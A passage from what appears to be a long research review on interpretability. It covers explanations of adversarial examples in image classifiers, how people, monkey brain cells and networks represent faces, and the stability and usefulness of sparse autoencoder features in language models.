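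Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts belonging to one kind of training, and not real features. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second. A pattern that helps classify new photographs must be present in them, whichever method finds it. A network trained without labels may still miss it, because such training gives the network no particular reason to keep a faint pattern that matters only for the label, and contrastive training makes it ignore small changes. The original non-robust images also came from networks trained with labels, although Li and colleagues report that features taken from the other kinds of network transferred badly too. The study does show that which faint patterns a network uses depends heavily on how it was trained, so an explanation that lists them would partly describe the training method.

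### Small parts of familiar things

A hidden cue could be a real pattern in the photograph and still be related to something people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of larger, readable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A tiny change can erase or imitate such a piece without affecting the animal's overall shape. They contrast these with features that respond to accidental patterns in the dataset that are unrelated to anything recognisable in the picture.

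To tell these apart, they trained networks on altered images in which only non-robust features predicted the label. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from the activations of an adversarially trained network, where only robust features were supposed to be useful. If the non-robust features were independent of the robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance.

The networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 with random targets, where chance is 10%. Visible features can leak into those images, so a stricter test used fixed targets, and the networks scored 11% to 14%. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, they scored 22% to 24% on the stricter test. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as lower bounds because the visible features were pulling the networks towards wrong answers.

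The effect is small on CIFAR-10, and it depends on the test images being free of non-robust features, which they may not be. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that training sets built by the same procedure still contain such features. A network trained on one of these supposedly robust sets kept only 2.0% accuracy under a fairly strong attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. So some of the accuracy that Springer and colleagues measured could have come from leftover non-robust features. Their proposal remains plausible, and it would make the contrast between readable and unreadable features less sharp, because someone shown the patch of nose might well recognise it. But they inferred the noses and whiskers from accuracy scores and did not find them in the networks.

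### Interference among stored features

Superposition can explain adversarial examples without hidden patterns in the data. Suppose the direction for one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred others. On a natural image few of the others are active, so the interference is small. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the first feature's reading, and can do the same at each layer. The change looks like noise because it slightly increases a hundred unrelated features.

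In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, storing 100 features in 20 units. To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 versions on data that ranged from dense to sparse. Vulnerability to adversarial attack rose with superposition. In a variant that used the original attack from Elhage and colleagues, the correlation was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped once, where the features formed opposite pairs.

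Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse effect by training models adversarially. This made the models store fewer features per dimension, and average interference in the standard models they compared was about twice that in the robust ones. In the toy model, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other. Sparser data also change the task, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have worked against the trend they found, since fewer active features give an attacker less to exploit.

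For a real network they used versions of ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. Superposition cannot be measured directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and treated a low reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The more robust networks had lower errors. Strong attacks also activated more dictionary entries than ordinary images did, 1.1 to 1.4 times as many in most layers and 2.8 times as many in the last, where the average rose from 126 to 351. But the more robust networks may have had lower errors because they had stopped using the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, leaving the autoencoder less to reconstruct.

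Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control superposition in a real network, and so cannot measure how much it contributes to the vulnerability. They still think it may be the primary cause.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting the attacks themselves. In their toy task, each input is a list of pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers than there are classes, using a matrix Wₑ, and then reads the evidence for class j along a direction wⱼ. The most effective small change δ for turning class j into class k is

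δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class to the extent that the class's direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ. The standard attack method repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The changes it found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 is typical of random directions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, a thousand attack attempts all failed.

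The toy task also shows that attacks can transfer because networks arrange the classes in similar ways. When the pieces of evidence were independent, different networks arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one fooled another 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, the rate rose to 98%. Transfer between networks is therefore weaker evidence for hidden predictive patterns than it first appeared.

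Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. The two-dimensional version was much less accurate (59% compared with 89%), so the explanation worked best in the less realistic network. Without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 by making the network use fewer of its dimensions. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

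These features are the classes themselves, such as trucks and cars, so the experiments do not show whether the finer cues behind them are readable. Neither team repeated the experiment with mislabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from those images because the attack contains interfering combinations of useful circuits. This is harder to accept than their account of why attacks succeed, because the new network starts from random weights and has no stored cat feature for the attack to interfere with. To do well on real cats, it must learn something from the altered images that is also present in real cats. This might be faint traces of fur or ears, if the features that overlap with "cat" in the first network tend to occur with cats. But then the signal is in the photographs, and the remaining dispute is whether people could name it.

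*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to join the two accounts in a small toy study. It proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, so that it has fewer features to store. The toy model had 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested.

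The design made this result very likely. The weak features were 30 times smaller, so they counted about 900 times less in the squared error, and an attack scaled to the whole input could easily overwhelm them. The model also reconstructed its input instead of classifying it, so the features had no label to predict, and "non-robust" here means small in magnitude. Elimadi acknowledges both limits. The study shows that the accounts are compatible, but gives little reason to think that real networks work this way.

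### Artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has overlooked a third possibility between signal and noise, the artefact. An artefact is something the method of observation adds to the result that still carries information. A lens flare in a photograph depends on the position and brightness of the light source, so it can help locate the sun. But its shape comes mostly from the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would have seen it.

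Another of Buckner's examples comes from approximating a signal by adding up smooth waves. Wherever the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot marks the position of the jump accurately but gives the wrong height, so people who know its cause can use it to locate the jump and ignore the height. Non-robust features might likewise be reliable predictors that exist only because of how a network processes images of a certain kind. Understanding their origin would then make them informative, even though they would never look like anything in the picture.

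However, a feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are properties of the feathers, and they may matter a great deal to other birds. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flare.

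Buckner proposes working out which design choices produce which features, checking whether a feature appears under very different methods, and testing whether changing it changes anything else in the world. Li and colleagues in effect ran a version of the second check, and found that non-robust features carry over to networks with a different design but mostly not to networks that learn in a different way. We would expect this if the features were artefacts of labelled training, but they could also be real patterns that only labelled training rewards.

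### An experiment that could decide

The data account and the interference account make different predictions only if hidden cues and superposition vary separately, and none of these studies varied both. Researchers could vary both in an experiment with computer-generated pictures, in which they know every property that predicts the label. Half the training sets would contain only readable features, and the other half would also contain a faint planted pattern that predicts the label. For each set, the researchers would train some networks with ample room for every feature and others with far too little. They would then attack each network, relabel the altered pictures with fixed targets, train new networks on them, and test those networks on unaltered pictures.

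| | Ample room for features | Too little room |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern planted | Only the data account predicts learning | Both accounts predict learning |
| Readable features only | Neither account predicts learning | Only the interference account predicts learning |

The results in the two cells where the accounts disagree would settle the question for these pictures. If new networks learned in both cells, both causes would be real, and the networks' accuracies would show how much each contributes. New networks should learn nothing from attacks built by Nakkiran's method in any cell, so including those attacks would check the procedure.

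Photographs are harder, because nobody has a full list of the patterns in them. Researchers would have to reduce superposition while keeping the images and the training method the same. The obvious way is to widen the layers, but a wider network may store more features and have just as much superposition as before.

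## What people and networks use to recognise faces

Faces are easier to study than most things in photographs because they have the same parts in much the same layout. Researchers can measure those parts, change them one at a time, and compare how people and networks respond.

### Telling men from women by measurement

In *What's the difference between men and women?*, Burton, Bruce and Dench (1993) showed people photographs of adults wearing swimming caps over their hair. Viewers judged their sex correctly 96% of the time. The researchers then looked for a formula that would do as well. They measured the faces of 91 men and 88 women from the front and the side, and used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of measurements that best separates two groups.

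| Measurements in the formula | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in the front view | 12 | 85% |
| Three-dimensional distances | 6 | 85% |
| Flat and three-dimensional measurements together | 16 | 94% |

Sixteen measurements are more than most people could weigh at once, but far fewer than the hundreds of cues needed under the pooling formula when each cue is barely better than chance. Under that formula, sixteen independent and equally good measurements reach 94% if each alone is right about 65% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because measurements of the same face overlap and differ in quality, but it suggests that the cues were moderately informative. Each can also be described plainly, for example as the distance between two points on the face.

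The number of measurements needed also depends on their type, since six three-dimensional distances did as well as twelve two-dimensional ones. *Geometric Facial Gender Scoring* (Gilani, Rooney and colleagues, 2014) describes later work that reached 96.8% and 98.7% accuracy on two sets of photographs with only eleven numbers per face. Each number combined the positions of 129 points, which made it harder to name than a single distance.

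Although the sixteen-measurement formula was almost as accurate as people, it probably did not use the same cues. Burton and colleagues found that its performance correlated with people's, but far from perfectly. According to Gilani and colleagues, its scores also did not track how masculine or feminine people found the faces. To predict such ratings, they asked 75 people to rate three-dimensional scans of 64 faces, and built their own score from straight-line distances and distances along the surface of the face. This score correlated with the ratings at up to 0.895.

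Networks can also differ from people on this task. Bülthoff, Manno and Zhao (2023), in *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently*, trained classifiers to judge sex from the activations of three object-recognition networks, then exaggerated or weakened whatever made each face distinctive. People judged sex best from faces with weakened distinctive features and worst from faces with exaggerated ones, but the classifiers showed a different pattern.

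Cues to sex also overlap with cues to emotion. Bayet, Pascalis and colleagues (2015) found in *Angry facial expressions bias gender categorization in children and adults* that adults and children as young as five or six are more likely to call an angry face male. The team used computer simulations to test whether angry faces look more like men's faces. The result depended on how they converted the same photographs into numbers, so a feature list that classifies faces well can still give the wrong reason for a human judgement.

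### Faces as points in a space

Recognising a particular person is harder than judging someone's sex, because there are thousands of possible answers. Most theories of how people do it start from face space, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. Each dimension is a feature, such as the thickness of the lips, and each face is a point. The average face lies at the centre, distinctive faces lie far from it, and similar faces lie close together. One person occupies a small region rather than a single point, because a face's appearance changes with age, lighting and expression.

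Experiments on adaptation support this picture. After people stare at one face for a while, their perception shifts along the line from that face through the average. *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain* explains that this shift makes a face further along the line easier to recognise and other faces harder to recognise.

The theory does not specify the dimensions, which could be a few properties with names or mixtures that nobody could describe. In 2004, Michael Lewis estimated mathematically that people would need between 15 and 22 dimensions to tell apart the thousands of faces they know.

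### Parts and wholes

Many psychologists argue that people perceive a face as a whole, so that the effect of one part depends on the others. They doubt that people recognise a face by adding up separate features. If they are right, a list of features with a weight for each would be the wrong kind of explanation, however long it was.

Several classic tests support this view. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces more than of other objects, although every part is still there. People also distinguish noses or mouths better in a whole upright face than alone. In the composite test, experimenters join the top half of one face to the bottom half of another. People find it harder to recognise the person in the top half when the halves line up than when one is shifted sideways.

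These results do not rule out that people recognise faces by adding up separate features. *Identifying Sources of Configurality in Three Face Processing Tasks* reports that turning faces upside down also reduced people's sensitivity to changes in a single feature, from 1.01 to 0.77 on a standard scale. Inversion may therefore impair recognition partly because people see each feature less well. In *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination*, the smallest difference people could detect between two faces was about 10% smaller when several parts differed than when only one did. This reduction was not statistically significant, but it is roughly what independent cues would give.

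### Cells that each measure one axis

Recordings from monkeys show how a brain might represent a face space. Macaques have several small areas, called face patches, in which many cells respond more to faces than to other things. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, found that a cell's firing rate there depended on a face's position along a single axis of face space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes the rule as

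r = c · f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of the face's features, c is the cell's list of weights and c₀ is a constant. Each cell therefore measures one direction in face space.

Chang and Tsao described faces using 50 features. According to the Simons Foundation's *Face Recognition Relies on Surprisingly Simple Code* (2017), 25 of them described the positions of parts of the face, such as the space between the eyes, and 25 described other properties, such as skin tone. Suppose a cell gives eye spacing a weight of 2 and skin tone a weight of 1. It will respond equally to a face one step above average in eye spacing and a face two steps above average in skin tone. A second cell with different weights can respond differently to the two faces. With 50 features, a face can change in 49 independent ways without changing a given cell's response. Chang and Tsao confirmed this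 by creating faces that looked very different but produced identical responses in single cells.

About 200 cells were enough to reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at. Recovering fifty unknown numbers takes at least fifty measurements, even if every measurement is perfect, so the need for many cells does not show that each one was a weak cue. The cells were also quite predictable once the researchers knew their axes. But a single cell has no simple meaning, because its axis can mix many features.

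Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected that the study never established what a negative result would look like. They asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would also have worked, given 50 dimensions to choose from. They also doubted that much can be learned about people from these monkey cells, because monkeys need hundreds of trials to learn to tell faces apart, and turning the faces upside down does not seem to hinder them. As with probes of a network, decoding faces from a group of cells does not prove that the animal uses those cells to recognise anyone.

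In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022), Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues questioned what the axes measure. They cut up photographs of ten monkeys and recombined the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies into realistic new images. Of the 208 face-selective cells they recorded, 135 clearly preferred the eyes, the mouth or the outer face. For one cell, the choice of mouth explained 47% of the variation in its response, the choice of eyes 1%, and the particular combination of the two another 1%.

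The axis rule predicts the small effect of combinations, because a weighted sum has no term for how eyes and mouth go together. Surprisingly, though, the weights were concentrated on one part of the face, which makes such a cell much easier to describe than one whose axis mixes features from all over the face. *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex* also supports a role for local features. At one recording site, image fragments predicted the differences in response to 41 individuals with a correlation of 0.90.

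Tsao's group later showed that the axes change over time. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) presented monkeys with 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and calculated each cell's axis in successive 20-millisecond intervals. At first, each cell's axis was much the same for faces as for objects and helped to detect whether a face was present. About 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the axis changed. In one face patch, 62% of the cells reversed their preference along the main dimensions, and many became sensitive to finer differences between faces.

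This partly answers the question about fruit, because a cell's axis for faces could not predict its responses to objects. Shi and colleagues identified faces better from the early responses when they used only a few cells, but better from the later responses when they used more, because the later responses carried information about more dimensions. They needed 79 dimensions to account for 90% of the variation in the early responses and 91 for the later ones.

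### A network that recognises 3,531 people

Researchers can record every unit in a face-recognition network and remove any of them. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million images of about 58,000 people. The network represents each face as the activations of 512 units. They tested it on 22,248 images of 3,531 people, then repeated the tests with random subsets of the units.

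They measured identification by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that two images of the same person get a higher similarity score than two images of different people, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1.

| Units used | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

The choice of units made little difference. Yet 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were smaller than 0.17 in absolute value, so different units supplied largely different information about who a person was.

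Sixteen units are enough for many comparisons between two faces, but picking one person out of thousands needs more, even though sixteen units score 0.95. If the system had to find someone among 3,000 strangers, it would, on average, rate about 150 of them as more like the target than the correct photograph.

Each unit was a strong cue to identity. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's activation on average, and at least 66% for every unit. With this many people and images, randomly assigning the images to people would give about 16%. Parde and colleagues point out that a unit can help identify people without detecting any particular person, because people differ in how strongly they activate it, and a low activation can be as informative as a high one.

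Single units contained much less information about other properties. The sex of the person explained an average of 0.45% of a unit's variation, and at most 4.1%. Viewpoint, the angle of the head, explained an average of 0.20%. But all 512 units together predicted sex with 91.1% accuracy and viewpoint to within about 7 degrees. Accuracy for sex fell steadily as the researchers removed units. Predictions of viewpoint were no better than chance with 32 units, and were accurate only with nearly half of the 512.

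The same 512 units thus provide strong cues for identity and weak cues for sex. Someone who recorded only a few units would conclude that they had nothing to do with sex, although all 512 together predict it well.

Parde and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. Information about identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 directions, sex mainly in those ranked about 150 to 200, and viewpoint in those above 200. Single units, by contrast, mixed all three. They concluded that researchers should not expect the units of such a network to have meanings of their own.

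In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (2022), Wang, Cao and colleagues found that some units in another face-recognition network responded selectively to certain identities, and showed that these units were important for recognition. This result gives single units a larger role than the previous one does, but the two are compatible, because a unit can respond most to a few people and still help to separate everyone else.

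### Checking the pooling formula

The figures for sex make it possible to test the pooling formula on a real network. If sex explains a share v of a unit's variation, and men and women are about equally common, the unit's strength is

η = √( v / (1 − v) )

With v = 0.0045, η is 0.067, and a guess of someone's sex from one such unit would be right about 53% of the time. For 512 independent units, the formula gives Φ(0.067 × √512), or about 94%. The observed accuracy was 91%, the accuracy expected from about 400 independent units.

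This is a rough estimate from published averages, and Parde and colleagues did not make it. It assumes that, among people of the same sex, each unit's activation is normally distributed and independent of the others, and that the classifier has found the best weights. The units can differ in strength, because with the best weights the accuracy depends only on the average of η².

The real units are not fully independent, but this need not reduce accuracy much. Their correlations are centred on zero, so some raise accuracy and others lower it, and discriminant analysis can subtract variation that units share. Errors in the learned weights would lower accuracy. These departures from the assumptions could partly offset each other, so the close match shows that hundreds of weak and nearly independent units are enough to explain the result, but it does not prove that the assumptions hold.

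A signal can also look weak in brain recordings because electrodes on the scalp pick up the blurred activity of very many cells. In *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals*, Wei, Robinson and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people who looked at 900 faces. They tried to tell from the recordings whether a face was one of the 200 that raters had found most masculine or one of the 200 most feminine. About 145 milliseconds after the face appeared, accuracy peaked at 51.67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet raters agreed closely about how masculine the faces were. Because of the blurring, we can infer little from the low accuracy about how strongly any one cell responds to sex.

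### A handful of critical features

The best evidence that a few nameable features matter for identity comes from experiments that change them. In *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) had people rate photographs of 100 white men on 20 features, such as lip thickness, eye colour and the distance between the eyes. They then edited some of the faces and asked other people whether the original and the edited version showed the same person. The more the 20 ratings had changed, the more different the two faces looked, with a correlation of 0.72.

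Raters agreed most about lip thickness, hair colour, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, and much less about mouth size and the distance between the eyes. Changes in the top five features alone correlated with perceived difference at 0.62, nearly as well as changes in all 20. It took 16 of the features with the least agreement to match that correlation.

Abudarham and Yovel then used parts from other photographs to replace either these five features or five that raters found hard to judge. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the edited face looked as similar to the original as a second photograph of the same man did, and 1 means it looked like someone else.

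| Change to the face | Average perceived difference |
|---|---|
| Five easily judged features, changed as much as possible | 1.03 |
| The same five, replaced from a randomly chosen face | 0.92 |
| Five features that are hard to judge, changed as much as possible | 0.47 |

Raters scored the random replacements as smaller changes than the changes to hard-to-judge features, but the random replacements altered perceived identity twice as much. The choice of features therefore mattered more than the size of the change. The easily judged features also tended to look the same from the front and at an angle, which would make them useful for recognising someone in a new photograph. Raters agreed much less about jaw width, chin shape and the proportions of the face when the viewpoint changed.

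In *Same critical features are used for identification of familiarized and unfamiliar faces*, Abudarham and Yovel extended the result to faces that people had come to know. In 2019, Abudarham, Shkiller and Yovel reported that a face-recognition network also relied on the same critical features. A network can therefore spread its description of a face over hundreds of units while its recognition of the face depends heavily on a few visible properties.

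The experiments do not show that five features are enough to recognise someone. If people could reliably distinguish five levels of each feature, there would be 3,125 combinations. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites an estimate that people know about 5,000 faces, so many of those would share a combination. Changing the other features also moved the face almost halfway to a different person. Parde and colleagues found identity information along about 150 directions in their network.

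The method also favours features that people can name, because the researchers wrote the list of 20 and chose the critical ones by how well raters agreed about them. It would miss a feature that everyone used but nobody could describe. Replacing the hair sometimes also changed its length and the height of the forehead. Hair colour would distinguish fewer people in populations where nearly everyone has dark hair.

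Blending faces weakens every feature at once, so it doesn't require a fixed list of features. The Max Planck Society's *How little information our brain needs to recognize a face* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to recognise the faces that went into a blend. On average they recognised half of them, but with ten faces in the blend they did no better than chance. They recognised friends and family more reliably than others. People can therefore recognise a face from a weakened version of it. But because blending weakens strong and faint features alike, the result cannot show whether people rely on a few strong features or many faint ones.

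### Networks that match people's judgements

Networks can predict quite well how similar two faces will look to people. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this means that networks and people use similar features. They used six networks of the same basic design. They had trained some to identify people, others to compress and rebuild pictures of faces, one to work out the three-dimensional shape, surface, pose and lighting behind a picture, and another to recognise ordinary objects.

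In all, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. For randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks predicted people's judgements about equally well. The researchers then searched for pairs on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, the two networks trained to identify or reconstruct artificial faces did clearly worse than the other four. None of the six fully accounted for people's judgements.

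The best network also depended on the test. When the pose varied, the network that inferred shape and lighting and one that had learned to rebuild real photographs did best. On randomly chosen photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify real people did better than all the others. So networks with different training can agree with people, and with each other, on ordinary faces for different reasons. To find out which features the networks share with people, researchers have to test them on faces for which different features lead to different answers.

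## Whether a spread-out signal can be redescribed with a few features

The number of features needed to describe a signal depends on which directions we use. Suppose a network has to tell cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1), and two of its units respond both to the animal and to the brightness of the picture, z:

a = y + 3z

b = y − 3z

If z is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, guessing the animal from the sign of either unit gives the right answer 63% of the time. But a + b always equals 2y, so the sum of the two units always gives the right answer. Information about the animal is therefore spread over both units but lies along a single direction. The difference between the units, 6z, gives the brightness.

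Changing the directions used to describe a layer can also spread out a signal that was concentrated. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer at random, most of its concept detectors disappeared, although the layer held the same information. A claim that a signal is compact or spread out therefore has to specify the directions used.

We can find the direction a + b without knowing whether its value comes from a detector for ears or from nine hundred faint pixel cues. In the face-recognition network that Parde and colleagues studied, a combination of 512 units predicted a person's sex, but we can't tell from this which parts of the face the prediction depended on. To explain a direction, we also need to know what the network does with it, because a probe can extract information that the network ignores.

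Sparse autoencoders leave the same gap, because researchers usually label a dictionary entry by reading the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026) object in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such labels are only correlational. They instead used the language model's weights to calculate which next tokens would become more likely from the direction an entry adds to the activations. For example, one entry in Gemma 2 9B would make "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" more likely.

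About a quarter of the entries in two Gemma 2 models favoured a coherent group of tokens, although this share depends on thresholds Liu and Deng chose. They removed some of these entries while the model ran. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the expected token more than removing another entry of similar strength did. Entries without a coherent group of tokens may still matter, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to. A label based on the texts that activate an entry would miss that role.

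### What the dictionaries leave out

A dictionary cannot fully describe a network if it fails to reconstruct part of the network's activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 do not reconstruct.

The linear formula that best predicted the error from the original activations accounted for about half of it, with a range of 15% to 72% between dictionaries. Missing dictionary entries would produce error that a linear formula can predict. If a network stores a feature along some direction and the dictionary has no entry for it, the missing part of the activations lies along that direction, where the formula can recover it. Larger dictionaries might find these features.

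The unpredictable part of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries per token was fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained a separate new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionary for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered directions.

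The model uses both parts of what the dictionaries miss. When Engels and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, next-token predictions got worse. Adding back either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

A better method of choosing which entries to activate reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Dictionary outputs from earlier parts of the model helped more, predicting between 4% and 14% of it. Some of the missing information may therefore be easier to describe by following the computation across layers than by enlarging one layer's dictionary.

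### Whether two runs find the same features

If a network had one correct list of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn nearly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if the directions used to detect them and the directions used to rebuild the activations both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

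Two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their entries. Two with about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A good description therefore doesn't show that an entry belongs to a unique list of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations.

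Disagreement was greater with larger dictionaries and smaller with longer training. Autoencoders that penalised total activity, like the ones described earlier, disagreed less than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active entries and set the rest to zero.

More training data also helps. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of entries that passed the same strict matching test in Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active entries across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

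| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Penalty on total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even with the smallest amount of data, the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activations accurately long before its entries stop changing.

Each percentage compares a shorter run with one reference, so it does not show how well two full-length runs would agree. The percentages may also overstate agreement. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will eventually bring dictionaries into agreement if training finds the best solution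 and there is only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data may not help.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the entries from one run had a close match in another. Paulo and Belrose found lower shares, but the two papers used different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions used to rebuild the activations.

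Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable entries, on which the runs disagreed, were active less often and contributed little. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable entries did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable entries often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable entries more often mentioned phrases.

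Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable entries are different descriptions of the same region. Similarly, we can give a position on a map by its distances north and east or north-east and north-west, and both pairs of directions cover the same plane. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one run worked almost as well on another run, as this explanation predicts. However, the unstable entries in each run covered around three fifths of the layer's dimensions, so two unrelated sets would also overlap a good deal.

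The team also built new dictionaries from the entries that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these rebuilt the activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries. So, at least in GPT-2, a dictionary can be made of reproducible entries and still reconstruct activations well. But anyone who bases an explanation on an entry from a single run should show that it reappears consistently in other runs.

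### Whether a few entries can match a probe

If dictionary entries correspond to the concepts a network uses, a few of them should be enough to answer many questions about a text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline came from a front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another.

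For each task, they found the dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two answers, then trained a simple classifier on 16 or 128 of them. They compared these classifiers with five kinds of probe trained on all the original activations. To imitate how someone would choose a method in practice, they selected the one that did best on some of the data and measured its performance on the rest. Adding the dictionary classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered average performance, although they selected a dictionary classifier for 14 of the tasks.

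The dictionaries didn't help on average when Kantamneni and colleagues supplied few examples, made one answer rare or gave some examples the wrong label. A small set of meaningful entries might have been expected to help most with such scarce or unreliable data, because it gives a classifier fewer irrelevant patterns to learn. The dictionaries also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not respond to the French translation.

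Earlier research at Anthropic found a small advantage for dictionary classifiers that used each entry's highest activity anywhere in the text. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 60 tasks, these classifiers outperformed ordinary probes limited to the last token in 19.6% of comparisons. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from restricting them to the last token.

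These results don't show that the signals needed hundreds of features. An ordinary probe may also use one direction. In the example of the two units, a probe trained on labelled pictures would find a + b without a dictionary, so even a perfect dictionary might offer little advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as one test of usefulness, not a rejection of the whole method. But using 128 entries worked better than using 16, so the information was often not concentrated in a handful of entries.

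In one case, a single entry that responded to ungrammatical sentences did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on a widely used grammar dataset, when both were tested on examples the dataset had mislabelled. However, the probe could also be used to show that the dataset contained such errors.

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported weak results on practical tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites that report as one reason to ask whether dictionaries recover meaningful features.

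### Readable entries without learned features

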